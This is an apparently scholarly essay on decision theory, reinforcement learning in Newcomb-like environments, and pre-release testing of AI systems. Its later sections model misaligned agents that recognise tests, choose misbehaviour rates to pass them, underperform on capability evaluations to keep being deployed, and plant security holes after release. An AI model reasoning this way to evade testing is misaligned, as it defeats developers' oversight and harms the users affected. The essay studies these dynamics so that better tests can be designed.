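The buyer can suppose that he had chosen the other box and consistently hold the contents of both boxes fixed. CDT loses him money because it also holds fixed his credences about the contents, even though his choice is evidence that he has picked the empty box. In the bets on the past and the laws, the agent cannot consistently hold all the facts themselves fixed when she supposes that she acts differently.

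A solution to one problem therefore need not solve the other. Holding the laws fixed does not protect the buyer, because a tiny difference in the distant past need not change the seller's prediction. Fusco looks for a ratifiable choice, and the buyer has none. Kment's advice depends on whether the buyer believes in determinism. If the buyer is certain of determinism, Kment's theory agrees with EDT and tells him to keep his dollar. If he is certain of indeterminism, it agrees with CDT and tells him to buy a box. Kment does not claim to have answered every counterexample to CDT.

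## Reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the policy

A follower of CDT buys one of the seller's boxes because his decision rule requires it, whereas a reinforcement learner starts without such a rule. It tries various acts and comes to repeat those that led to high rewards, so how it treats a predictor depends on its experience.

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent acts, and the current state and the act together determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. A policy gives the probability of each act in each state. It affects the environment only through the acts that the agent actually performs.

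In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) let rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy as well. They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. Suppose a company wants to know whether careful driving is worth the extra travel time, and has the car choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days have fewer accidents, so the company makes all its cars careful. Drivers then learn that these cars never take risks, and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much slower than in the experiment and some of the gain in safety disappears, because the experiment measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, not the effect of being known to drive carefully. Human drivers have bullied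 cautious self-driving cars in this way.

### Learning what an act is worth

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing and the visible box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which act it will draw. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. One-boxing then earns 10*p* on average, and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. The policy as a whole earns

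*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

so the best policy is always to take one box, for 10 points. Yet under every policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act. Such a learner usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Suppose it starts by taking one box 99% of the time. One-boxing earns it 9.9 points on average, but its rare experiments with two-boxing earn 14.9. Like the car company, it is testing single acts while its reputation stays the same. It begins to two-box more often, and the opaque box is then full less often. Two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner ends up two-boxing almost always and earning about 5 points.

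The result is different if the predictor foresees each particular choice. Bell and colleagues point out that if its accuracy is fixed and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. With an accurate predictor, one-boxing usually yields 10 points and two-boxing 5, so the learner takes one box. Vanessa Kosoy was considering this kind of case when she commented on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019) that any reinforcement learner facing Newcomb's problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The learner comes to treat its choice as the cause of the money, regardless of the physical order of events. Kosoy expected two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices.

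Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that knows the probability of each action more realistic for AI than one that knows which action will be taken. A program can draw random numbers that outsiders can't foresee, but someone who has read its code, or sampled its behaviour often enough, can estimate how likely it is to take each action.

### Death in Damascus

A problem from Gibbard and Harper illustrates which policies a value-based learner can settle on. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so he would do better to choose the other. Neither choice is ratifiable, because each stops looking best once he is sure of making it.

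Now suppose Death knows only the man's probabilities, and survival is worth 10. If the man stays with probability *d*, Death waits in Damascus with probability *d*. Staying is worth 10(1 − *d*), fleeing is worth 10*d*, and the policy averages 20*d*(1 − *d*). Always going to the same city yields 0, and the highest average is 5, when *d* is one half. Both cities are then equally safe, so he has no reason to prefer either. A policy is ratifiable in this sense if, while the agent follows it, no act is better than the acts it takes.

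Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate for any policy it converges to, and that it eventually takes almost only the acts with the highest estimates. Suppose the learner were converging to a policy under which some other act was better than the ones it takes. If it kept exploring, its estimates would come to reflect this and it would take the better act more often, so it could not be converging to that policy.

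A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, without sudden jumps. The buyer in the previous section had no ratifiable option, but he could not randomise.

A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In Death in Damascus the ratifiable policy is the best available, but in Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing, which earns half as much as one-boxing. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose an agent and a copy with the same policy each pick *a* or *b*. They get 2 points each if both pick *a*, 1 each if both pick *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always picking *a* is ratifiable, but so is always picking *b*, because a learner whose copy nearly always picks *b* gains nothing by trying *a*. Picking *a* one third of the time is also ratifiable, and earns only two thirds of a point on average.

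In any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. Value-based learners can therefore settle only on defection in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training also moved Kimi toward defection, although by a different method.

This conclusion may not hold for a learner that stops exploring. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner need only converge to a policy under which all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy of always doing the same thing meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that gave up on two-boxing after a few unlucky trials could keep collecting 10 points indefinitely, because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn more.

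### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even if one exists. Epsilon-greedy, a common method, takes the act with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction of trials, when it chooses at random. In Death in Damascus it can never settle on an even mixture, because at any moment it strongly favours one city. It stays in Damascus until its estimate for Aleppo is higher, then moves there until the order reverses. Over a long period it may divide its time equally between the two, but Death responds to its current policy and is nearly always in the same city. With 1% exploration it averages about 0.2 points a day, while the even mixture would earn 5.

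Softmax learners can mix more gradually. They take every act with some probability, and favour acts with higher estimates. The lower a parameter called the "temperature", the closer they come to always taking the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5 points. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In thousands of simulated runs of 5,000 rounds each, softmax learners reliably found this policy, provided the temperature fell slowly enough.

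Reinforcement learners do not always converge to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each act with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero will almost surely not converge to that policy.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their simulations, both kinds of learner kept shifting between the three moves, and the epsilon-greedy learners did so in longer and longer cycles. They have not proved that this continues forever. The only ratifiable policy in this game is to play each move with equal probability, which earns −3 on average. Always playing rock would draw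 every round and earn 0, but a learner that does so soon discovers that it could win by playing paper.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Bell and colleagues left open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which don't need to choose acts by their estimated values. These methods adjust the policy's parameters in whichever direction seems to raise the average reward. Whether they find one-boxing, the best policy in Newcomb's problem, depends on how they calculate that direction.

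The average reward there is 5 + 5*p*, so it rises by 5 points per unit of *p*. This rate is the sum of two effects. With the contents of the box fixed, moving probability from two-boxing to one-boxing loses 5 points per unit. But raising *p* also fills the box more often, which gains 10 points per unit. The usual policy-gradient formula includes only the first effect, because it assumes that the environment stays fixed. It therefore pushes the learner towards two-boxing, just as value estimates do.

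A separate line of research, on performative reinforcement learning, studies environments that respond to the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a performatively stable policy, which is the best response to the environment it brings about, from a performatively optimal one, which gets the most reward once the environment has responded. Stability is essentially ratifiability, so two-boxing is stable in Newcomb's problem, while one-boxing is optimal. The usual way to find a stable policy is to repeatedly deploy a policy, collect data, and retrain on those data as if the environment were fixed.

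*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the complete formula, which adds two terms to the usual one to account for how a change of policy shifts the rewards and the transitions. In one example, a bank's approval rate changes how much capital people have, and so changes the credit scores of later applicants. In a simulated grid world, the paper's method reached an average return of about 18, while the two existing methods that aim for stability made little progress. The method's guarantees hold only if the environment responds smoothly, and even then they allow for some shortfall. To use the formula, a learner also needs a model of how the environment responds to its policy, which it can't get from data on a single policy.

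Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, do without such a model. Their algorithm changes the whole policy slightly in two opposite directions, measures how well each version does in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better one. In Newcomb's problem, it might compare *p* = 0.4 with *p* = 0.6, find that they earn 7 and 8 points, and raise *p*. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly and weakly enough compared with a term that rewards randomness. But halving the permitted error requires roughly sixteen times as many policy evaluations. For the car company, each evaluation would mean putting a fleet on the road and waiting for other drivers to get used to it.

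Without smoothness, even a stable policy may not exist. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the learner draw a policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. A simple algorithm then always reaches a weak kind of stability, in which no change of acts looks worthwhile when situations are weighted by how often the learner now meets them. But a different policy might do better by reaching situations that the learner rarely meets. Mandal gives an example in which every mixture of policies can be improved in this way.

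### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent could reason about an environment that responds to its policy instead of relying on trial and error. An ordinary Bayesian agent does this by assigning probabilities to a list of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees hold only if one of them is true or nearly true. This condition is hard to meet if the environment contains predictors as complicated as the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis leaves a set of possibilities open, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

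Kosoy described the idea before it had that name, using a case called XOR blackmail. A house gets termites with probability *t*, whatever its owner does, and they cost her *c*. A predictor sends her a letter demanding money, but only if she has termites and will refuse to pay, or has no termites and will pay. If she receives the letter and pays, she therefore has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't prevent termites.

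Suppose this happens every year and a learner considers two partial hypotheses. Under the first hypothesis, termites come with probability *t* whether or not the learner pays, so it is guaranteed to lose at most *tc* a year on average if it never pays. Under the second, termites stay away whenever the learner pays. This also fits everything the learner will ever observe, but it doesn't guarantee that a letter will come, so in the worst case the learner loses *c*. The first hypothesis offers the better guarantee, and a learner that acts on it refuses to pay.

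Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a farmer has two hypotheses, A and B, and can't assign probabilities to them. On both, the season is equally likely to be dry or wet. A dry season earns her 10 on A and nothing on B, whatever she does. In a wet season she must choose a crop:

| | Wet season, on A | Wet season, on B | Worst case before the season | Worst case after rain, ignoring the dry branch |
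|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | 8 | 4 (on B) | 2 (on A) |
| Beans | 5 | 5 | 2.5 (on B) | 5 |

Before the season she plans to grow rice if it rains. If she then forgets about the dry season once the rain comes, she switches to beans. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the value of the branch that the observation has ruled out. It represents a hypothesis by a weighted probability distribution and an extra number, *b*, and values a return *f* at

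λ × E[*f*] + *b*

where λ is the weight and E[*f*] is the expected return. When the rain rules out the dry season, the dry season's share of the expected return moves into *b*. For the farmer, *b* becomes 5 on A and 0 on B. Rice is then still worth 4 in the worst case and beans 2.5, so she keeps to her plan. An agent that pays up in counterfactual mugging gives weight to an unrealised branch in a similar way.

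In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a single state. In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that gave rewards more often also sometimes took 1,000 points from the player. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had started out 99% sure of being in a safe one had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically lost about 40 points because of its caution, while a well-informed Bayesian agent lost less than one.

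They also gave the agent Newcomb's problem, with these rewards:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent takes one box with probability *p*. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor (α = 1) thus predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a useless one (α = 0.5) predicts it half the time regardless. On average, the policy earns 10 times the probability that one-boxing is predicted, plus 1 point whenever the agent takes both boxes. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 gains 10(2α − 1) points from the opaque box and loses 1 from the visible box, so always one-boxing is better only if α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.52, for example, always one-boxing earns 5.2 and always two-boxing earns 5.8,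 because the prediction depends so little on the policy that the sure point is worth more. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

The agent did not learn any of this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy. They acknowledge that there was "nothing to be learned". The agent had only one fully specified hypothesis, so its beliefs never changed and it had no worst case to guard against. It calculated the expected reward of each policy on a list and chose the best, as a follower of UDT would. Aryal and colleagues write that EDT takes one box for a different and less sound reason, but both methods can choose the same act here, so the experiment doesn't test that claim. The experiment shows that the program handles a known predictor correctly, but not that an infra-Bayesian learner could discover one.

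### Which theory does training produce?

A value-based learner estimates the average reward that follows each act, which is closer to the quantity that EDT uses than to the one CDT uses. Bell and colleagues' results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning produces followers of CDT. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent that repeats what has worked ends up following EDT. If a predictor foresees each choice, such a learner takes one box, as EDT recommends.

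If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, and the agent knows them too, then EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Likewise, EDT recommends that a language model defect against its copy if the model knows how often each of them cooperates. The learner's two-boxing therefore shows only that it assigns credit to acts, not that it follows CDT rather than EDT. A learner that assigns credit to whole policies, as Chen and Huang's does, takes one box against either predictor.

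The source of the reward also affects what an agent learns. Many AI systems get their rewards from a person or program that judges their answers, not from the outcomes. Oesterheld (2019) shows that two decision theories then guide the agent: the one it uses to maximise its score and the one its overseer uses to calculate that score. A developer who graded answers to Newcomb's problem by CDT, without filling any boxes, would teach a model to recommend taking both boxes. The model might learn this even if it used evidential decision theory to pursue a high score.

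Some behaviour may be impossible to learn from rewards for actions. Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from observation that a predictor's payments depend on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She suggested letting the agent commit in advance, which would make the dependence visible. In the same discussion, Abram Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and Kosoy replied that commitments should expire.

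These theorems concern the long-run behavior of simple learners in one repeated environment. They don't determine what a language model will do, since it is trained on arguments for competing decision theories before reinforcement learning begins, and it may apply what it learns to situations unlike its training. The theorems do give a reason to check whether the rewards in any training process arrive before or after the rest of the world has responded to the policy. If they arrive before, as in the car company's experiment, training can't teach the system how its reputation will help or hurt it. The response can also come from the developer, who may change or withhold a model because of how it behaves in tests.

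## Testing an AI system in constructed situations

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually tests it on prepared inputs and holds it back if the results are bad enough. These inputs present constructed situations, which someone describes, simulates or stages to find out how an agent responds. A developer who runs such tests is a predictor, because she forecasts how the system would behave in public use and acts on the forecast. If she decides against release, she never sees the behaviour she forecast, just as the driver who leaves a non-payer in the desert never sees him refuse to pay.

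But the driver has to judge a man by his face, whereas the developer can run the program. A trained model is a fixed function that turns each input into an output or, if it draws its text at random, into a probability for each possible output. "What would it do on this input?" is therefore an input-level counterfactual, which she can settle by running the model, several times if the outputs vary. However, the staged inputs may differ from the ones the model receives after release, and she cannot build some inputs in advance at all.

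### How close can a staged input come to a real one?

Staged inputs can mislead a developer even if the system has no stake in the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, that the situations are unrepresentative, and that models can generally recognise them as tests. They start instead from real conversations between people and an earlier model. They remove identifying details, keep the first part of each conversation and have the new model write the next reply. They take the share of bad replies as their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

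Their forecasts were more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult conversations. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted the trend in errors correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The method also works with public collections of chats, so outside researchers can use it without OpenAI's private records. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had begun using the method alongside its other safety checks.

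Replaying conversations narrows the first gap, because everything in the conversation except the last reply really happened. But the people in them were talking to the old model, and they may use a more capable one differently. A low average rate of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations is also weak evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI has found that it can be unclear from their written reasoning whether they believe they are in a test or in training. In the replayed conversations, models suspected a test about as often as in real use.

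### A test that the agent can recognise

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, diesel cars polluted far less in tests than on the road. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to argue that developers should design tests for systems that may respond to the test itself. A system doesn't need wishes or consciousness to do this, because selection can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, researchers wanted digital organisms that replicated slowly, so they checked replication rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

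In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse testing as a game between a developer and an agent of unknown type. An aligned agent wants what the developer wants, while a misaligned agent prefers an action that the developer considers bad. The developer can only stage the task some number of times, watch, and decide whether to release the agent to do the task for real. She cannot punish the agent or remove any of its options. If she doesn't release it, both get a payoff of 0. The agent's behaviour in a test affects the payoffs only by influencing her decision.

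If the agent knows which occasions are tests, it behaves well in every test whether or not it is aligned. The developer therefore cannot tell which type it is, and a misaligned agent does what it likes after release.

Now suppose the agent cannot tell a test from the real task and doesn't remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. The assumption is more natural for a program than for a person, because a developer can run many copies of a program or restart it from the same state each time. Since every occasion looks the same to the agent, its probability of misbehaving, *p*, must be the same on all of them.

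### One test or two

Suppose the developer runs *n* tests and releases the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. After release it does the task once, and good conduct is then worth 1 to it and bad conduct 3. It passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and release is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 3 = 1 + 2*p* to it, so its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ × (1 + 2*p*)

With no tests, the agent always misbehaves and gets 3. With one test, the payoff is 1 + *p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 1.125 when *p* = 1/4. The agent then fails the test a quarter of the time and, if it passes, misbehaves a quarter of the time after release. With two tests, the payoff falls at a rate of 6*p*(1 − *p*) as *p* rises, so the agent always behaves well and gets 1.

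Tests therefore have two effects, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. Screening is catching a misaligned agent before release, and disciplining is making it behave better afterwards. Which effect dominates depends on how the agent feels about being released and behaving well. Let *g* be the value of that outcome to the agent, with bad conduct still worth 3. The best *p* is then

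1 − *n*/(*n* + 1) × 3/(3 − *g*)

or zero if this is negative. Each cell below gives the agent's rate of misbehaviour, followed by its chance of passing every test.

| Value of good conduct after release | 1 test | 2 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, passes 75% | 0%, passes 100% | 0%, passes 100% |
| 0 | 50%, passes 50% | 33%, passes 44% | 9%, passes 39% |
| −1 | 63%, passes 38% | 50%, passes 25% | 32%, passes 2% |

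An agent in the top row would rather be released and behave well than not be released, so two tests are enough to make it always behave well. An agent in the bottom row would rather not be released than always behave well, so it still misbehaves at a substantial rate, and ten tests almost always catch it.

### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

The middle row is the least comfortable for a developer, and Kovařík and colleagues illustrate it with a larger example. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned assistant's goal is to write code with security holes.

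One could make a simple safety argument by assuming that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so if an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned would be below 1 in 20,000.

But suppose the misaligned assistant picks its rate to suit the tests. If it gets nothing from writing secure code, its best rate is 1 in 1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does, it introduces about ten security holes in 10,000 uses. A clean record now lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. More tests would make the assistant lower its rate, which would reduce the damage but hardly change the 27% figure. Ten holes are already far fewer than the 10,000 the same assistant would produce if it could recognise the tests.

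### Does the developer have to keep her word?

In counterfactual mugging and the bomb case, an agent does better with a policy she would later prefer to abandon. The developer can face the same problem.

The agent in the bottom row loses 1 by behaving well after release, and it will accept release as long as it has to behave well no more than three quarters of the time. If the developer gains 1 from good conduct and loses 1 from bad, releasing an agent that behaves well 70% of the time is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to her, which is better than catching it and getting nothing. She can hold this agent to that rate by running a very large number of tests and committing to release any agent that behaves well in at least 70% of them, because the agent will then behave just well enough to pass.

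This works only if she would turn away an agent that fell short. If she is free to change her mind and the agent behaves well more than half the time, she gains by releasing it whatever the tests showed. Failing a test then has no consequences for the agent, so it has no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, she can never gain more than she would by releasing only aligned agents. She can gain that much, or very close to it, if she can run enough tests. Screening doesn't depend on commitment in the same way, because she doesn't want to release an agent she has caught.

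Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers every test but doesn't know how many there will be. A developer who can commit to a random number of tests does just as well against this agent. If she can't commit, testing doesn't help her, because a misaligned agent is bound to misbehave on some occasion when her plan requires her to release it. She would then back out unless she was already confident that the agent was aligned.

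### What the calculation leaves out

The agent in these examples learns nothing about where it is. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) treats "test or deployment" as a hidden variable that anything in the agent's input may carry information about. Chen and colleagues show that a developer who can run enough tests will catch nearly every misaligned agent of the kind in the bottom row, even if its inputs contain clues, provided that anything the agent might observe after release could also appear in a test. Kovařík and colleagues find that without that condition, extra tests sometimes make no difference. They add that a test can detect only the kinds of harm the tester can recognise.

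The incentives are different when the developer is measuring what a system can do, because she may restrict a system that scores too well on a dangerous skill. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), an agent that values its future deployment has a reason to underperform on such a test, and that reason gets stronger the more the result affects deployment. We therefore can't work out the value of a more informative test by assuming that the agent's behaviour would stay the same, just as the car company couldn't learn the effect of a reputation from one day's driving.

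Chen and colleagues also assume that an agent cares about a test only because of the decision that follows. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold if the developer responds to a bad result by training and testing a new agent. A misaligned agent loses less by failing the test if its successor is likely to have similar goals, so assigning a payoff of 0 to every unreleased agent is then too simple.

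### The absent-minded driver

An agent that might be in a test is uncertain about its own position rather than about how the world works. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. The best-known example in game theory is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s.

A man is driving home at night along a road with two identical turnings. The first leads to a dangerous district, the second leads home, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel. When he reaches a turning, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The district is worth 0 to him, home 3 and the motel 1. If he turns off with probability *p* at each turning he reaches, his average payoff is (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/4. This is the same formula as for the agent facing one test. Driving past the first turning corresponds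 to passing the test, and turning off corresponds to misbehaving.

Whether he will keep to this plan when he is at a turning depends partly on how likely he thinks it is to be the first one. There are two main ways of working this out. One is to count visits over many trips on which he follows the plan. He reaches the first turning on every trip and the second on three trips out of four, so 4 in 7 visits are to the first. The other is to give each kind of trip its ordinary probability and divide that equally among the turnings he reaches on it. He reaches only one turning on a quarter of trips and both on the rest, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8.

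Philosophers call the first method thirding and the second halfing, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Thirders think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third, and halfers think she should give it one half.

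Under CDT, the driver varies only his present act and assumes he will follow the plan at any other turning. If he uses thirding, turning off is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Driving on is worth 1.5 if this is the first turning and 1 if it is the second, which averages to 4/7 × 1.5 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/7. The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he uses halfing, driving on is worth 21/16 and turning off only 18/16, so he will want to turn off less often than he planned.

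Under EDT, choosing a probability now is evidence that he chooses the same one at the other turning. With halfing, this gives him the same calculation as when he made the plan. With thirding, trips with two turnings count double, so he wants to turn off more often. The table shows the probability of turning off at which each combination settles.

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 25% | 19% |
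| EDT | 42% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues note that these two successes hold in general. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best advance plan is compatible with CDT and thirding, and Oesterheld and Conitzer proved the same for EDT and halfing. The results about testing assume an agent that uses one of these combinations or follows the best plan. With the payoffs above, an agent that combined EDT with thirding would misbehave in 42% of cases instead of 25%. A single test would catch it more often, but it would also do more harm if it passed.

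### Which decision theory does the argument need?

An agent in this position therefore has a reason to behave well whichever theory it follows. A UDT agent compares policies, so it doesn't need to estimate whether it is in a test. A CDT agent can reason that if this is a test, its conduct will cause or prevent its release, much as Neal's chooser takes one box because she may be the simulation. As in Neal's case, this reasoning requires the agent to care about what happens in the real world even if it is in a test.

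*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also reaches a result that doesn't depend on the dispute over Newcomb's problem, this time for two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, the agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. If the simulated agents have nothing to watch, the real ones can tell that they are real, and everyone defects. The paper therefore has the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation runs. An agent who is about to choose then has only a 1% chance of being real.

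Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 1. An agent that defects gets 2 if it is real. If it isn't, the agents above it defect in response and it gets 0, so defecting is worth only 0.02. Two-boxers can accept this argument, because the defection affects the real agents through what they see. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to one that the players repeat indefinitely. Like a repeated game, it has equilibria that are unfair to one player.

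All this changes if the developer can predict an agent's conduct by inspecting its code or internal workings, without running it. An agent that finds itself doing the task then knows it has already been released. Neither CDT nor EDT gives it any further reason to behave well, just as neither gives the rescued hitchhiker a reason to pay. Only a theory that ranks policies or program outputs would still recommend good conduct.

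### Computing what a tested agent would do

Theorists worked out such problems by hand until *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced benchmarks for solving them by computer. Its 61 problems are of three kinds, one of which models testing in simulation. The larger testing problems include several scenarios and several rounds of deployment, so an agent may behave perfectly in one scenario only in order to gain more by misbehaving in another.

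In a simple testing problem, an agent gets 10 for behaving badly after release and 1 for behaving well. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second with probability 4/5. If the agent fails either test, it gets 0. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives an average payoff of about 2.43.

An agent that reasons one act at a time can get stuck with a worse policy. Suppose it always misbehaves. It gets 10 when the developer skips the tests, for an average of 2. Now suppose it behaves well just once. If there was no test, it would get 9 less, for an average loss of 1/5 × 9 = 1.8. If it was in the first test, it would pass and have a 1/5 chance of immediate release, for an average gain of 4/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1.6. The single change loses 0.2 on average, even though changing the whole policy would gain 0.43.

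Tewolde and colleagues call a policy that no such single change can improve a CDT equilibrium. It resembles the ratifiable policies that value-based learners settle on. Finding the best policy is computationally hard, and a commercial program guaranteed to find it finished only 28% of the problems, so they used faster methods to search for CDT equilibria. One family of methods, called regret matching, shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. Its standard version matched the best value any method found on about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent. On one testing problem with about four million positions, a variant of regret matching took 7 minutes, while gradient descent took 45.

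On the smaller testing problems, where the commercial program could establish the true optimum, the faster methods found it too. But Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which all the faster methods end up at an equilibrium arbitrarily far below the optimum. A developer who works out how a perfectly rational agent would respond to her tests may therefore be wrong about a system that reached its policy by small adjustments. The experiments computed strategies for abstract agents and did not test language models, so they do not show which policy a language model would reach.

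### Inputs that nobody can build

A developer cannot show a system a correct solution to a problem that nobody has solved, or real news from ten years in the future, no matter how realistic her tests are. The function still returns an output for every such input, so there is a fact about what the system would do, but she can't learn it by running the system.

Paul Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* and Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, both posts from 2019, proposed a way around this. In ordinary adversarial training, a person or program searches for inputs on which a system misbehaves, and the developer trains the system to behave well on them. In the relaxed version, the searcher only has to describe a class of inputs. An overseer then estimates how likely a real input is to belong to that class and how likely the system is to misbehave on such an input.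 If one input in 1,000 would belong to the class and the system would misbehave on a fifth of those, the risk is 1 in 5,000. The developer trains the system to reduce the highest risk the searcher can find.

The second estimate is harder because the overseer has no input on which to test the system. She has to infer the system's response from its internal workings, so Hubinger expected the method to depend on progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks.

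Latent adversarial training later made parts of the idea practical. Stephen Casper and colleagues applied it to unforeseen failures in 2024. The searcher changes the numbers inside the network partway through a calculation instead of changing the input, so the developer can train the system on internal states without knowing which inputs would lead to them. But some of these states may correspond to no possible input, and the changes may miss states that real inputs would produce.

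Others try to estimate the risk directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a limited set of test questions to the worst results a developer should expect from up to a thousand times as many. This helps with rare inputs that come from the same source as the test questions, but an input that nobody can yet build may come from a different one.

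In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how likely small models were to produce outputs too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. With one group of methods, they searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for the search. With the other, they extrapolated from the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and the search methods were more accurate. But only extrapolation could in principle work when there is no such input to find.
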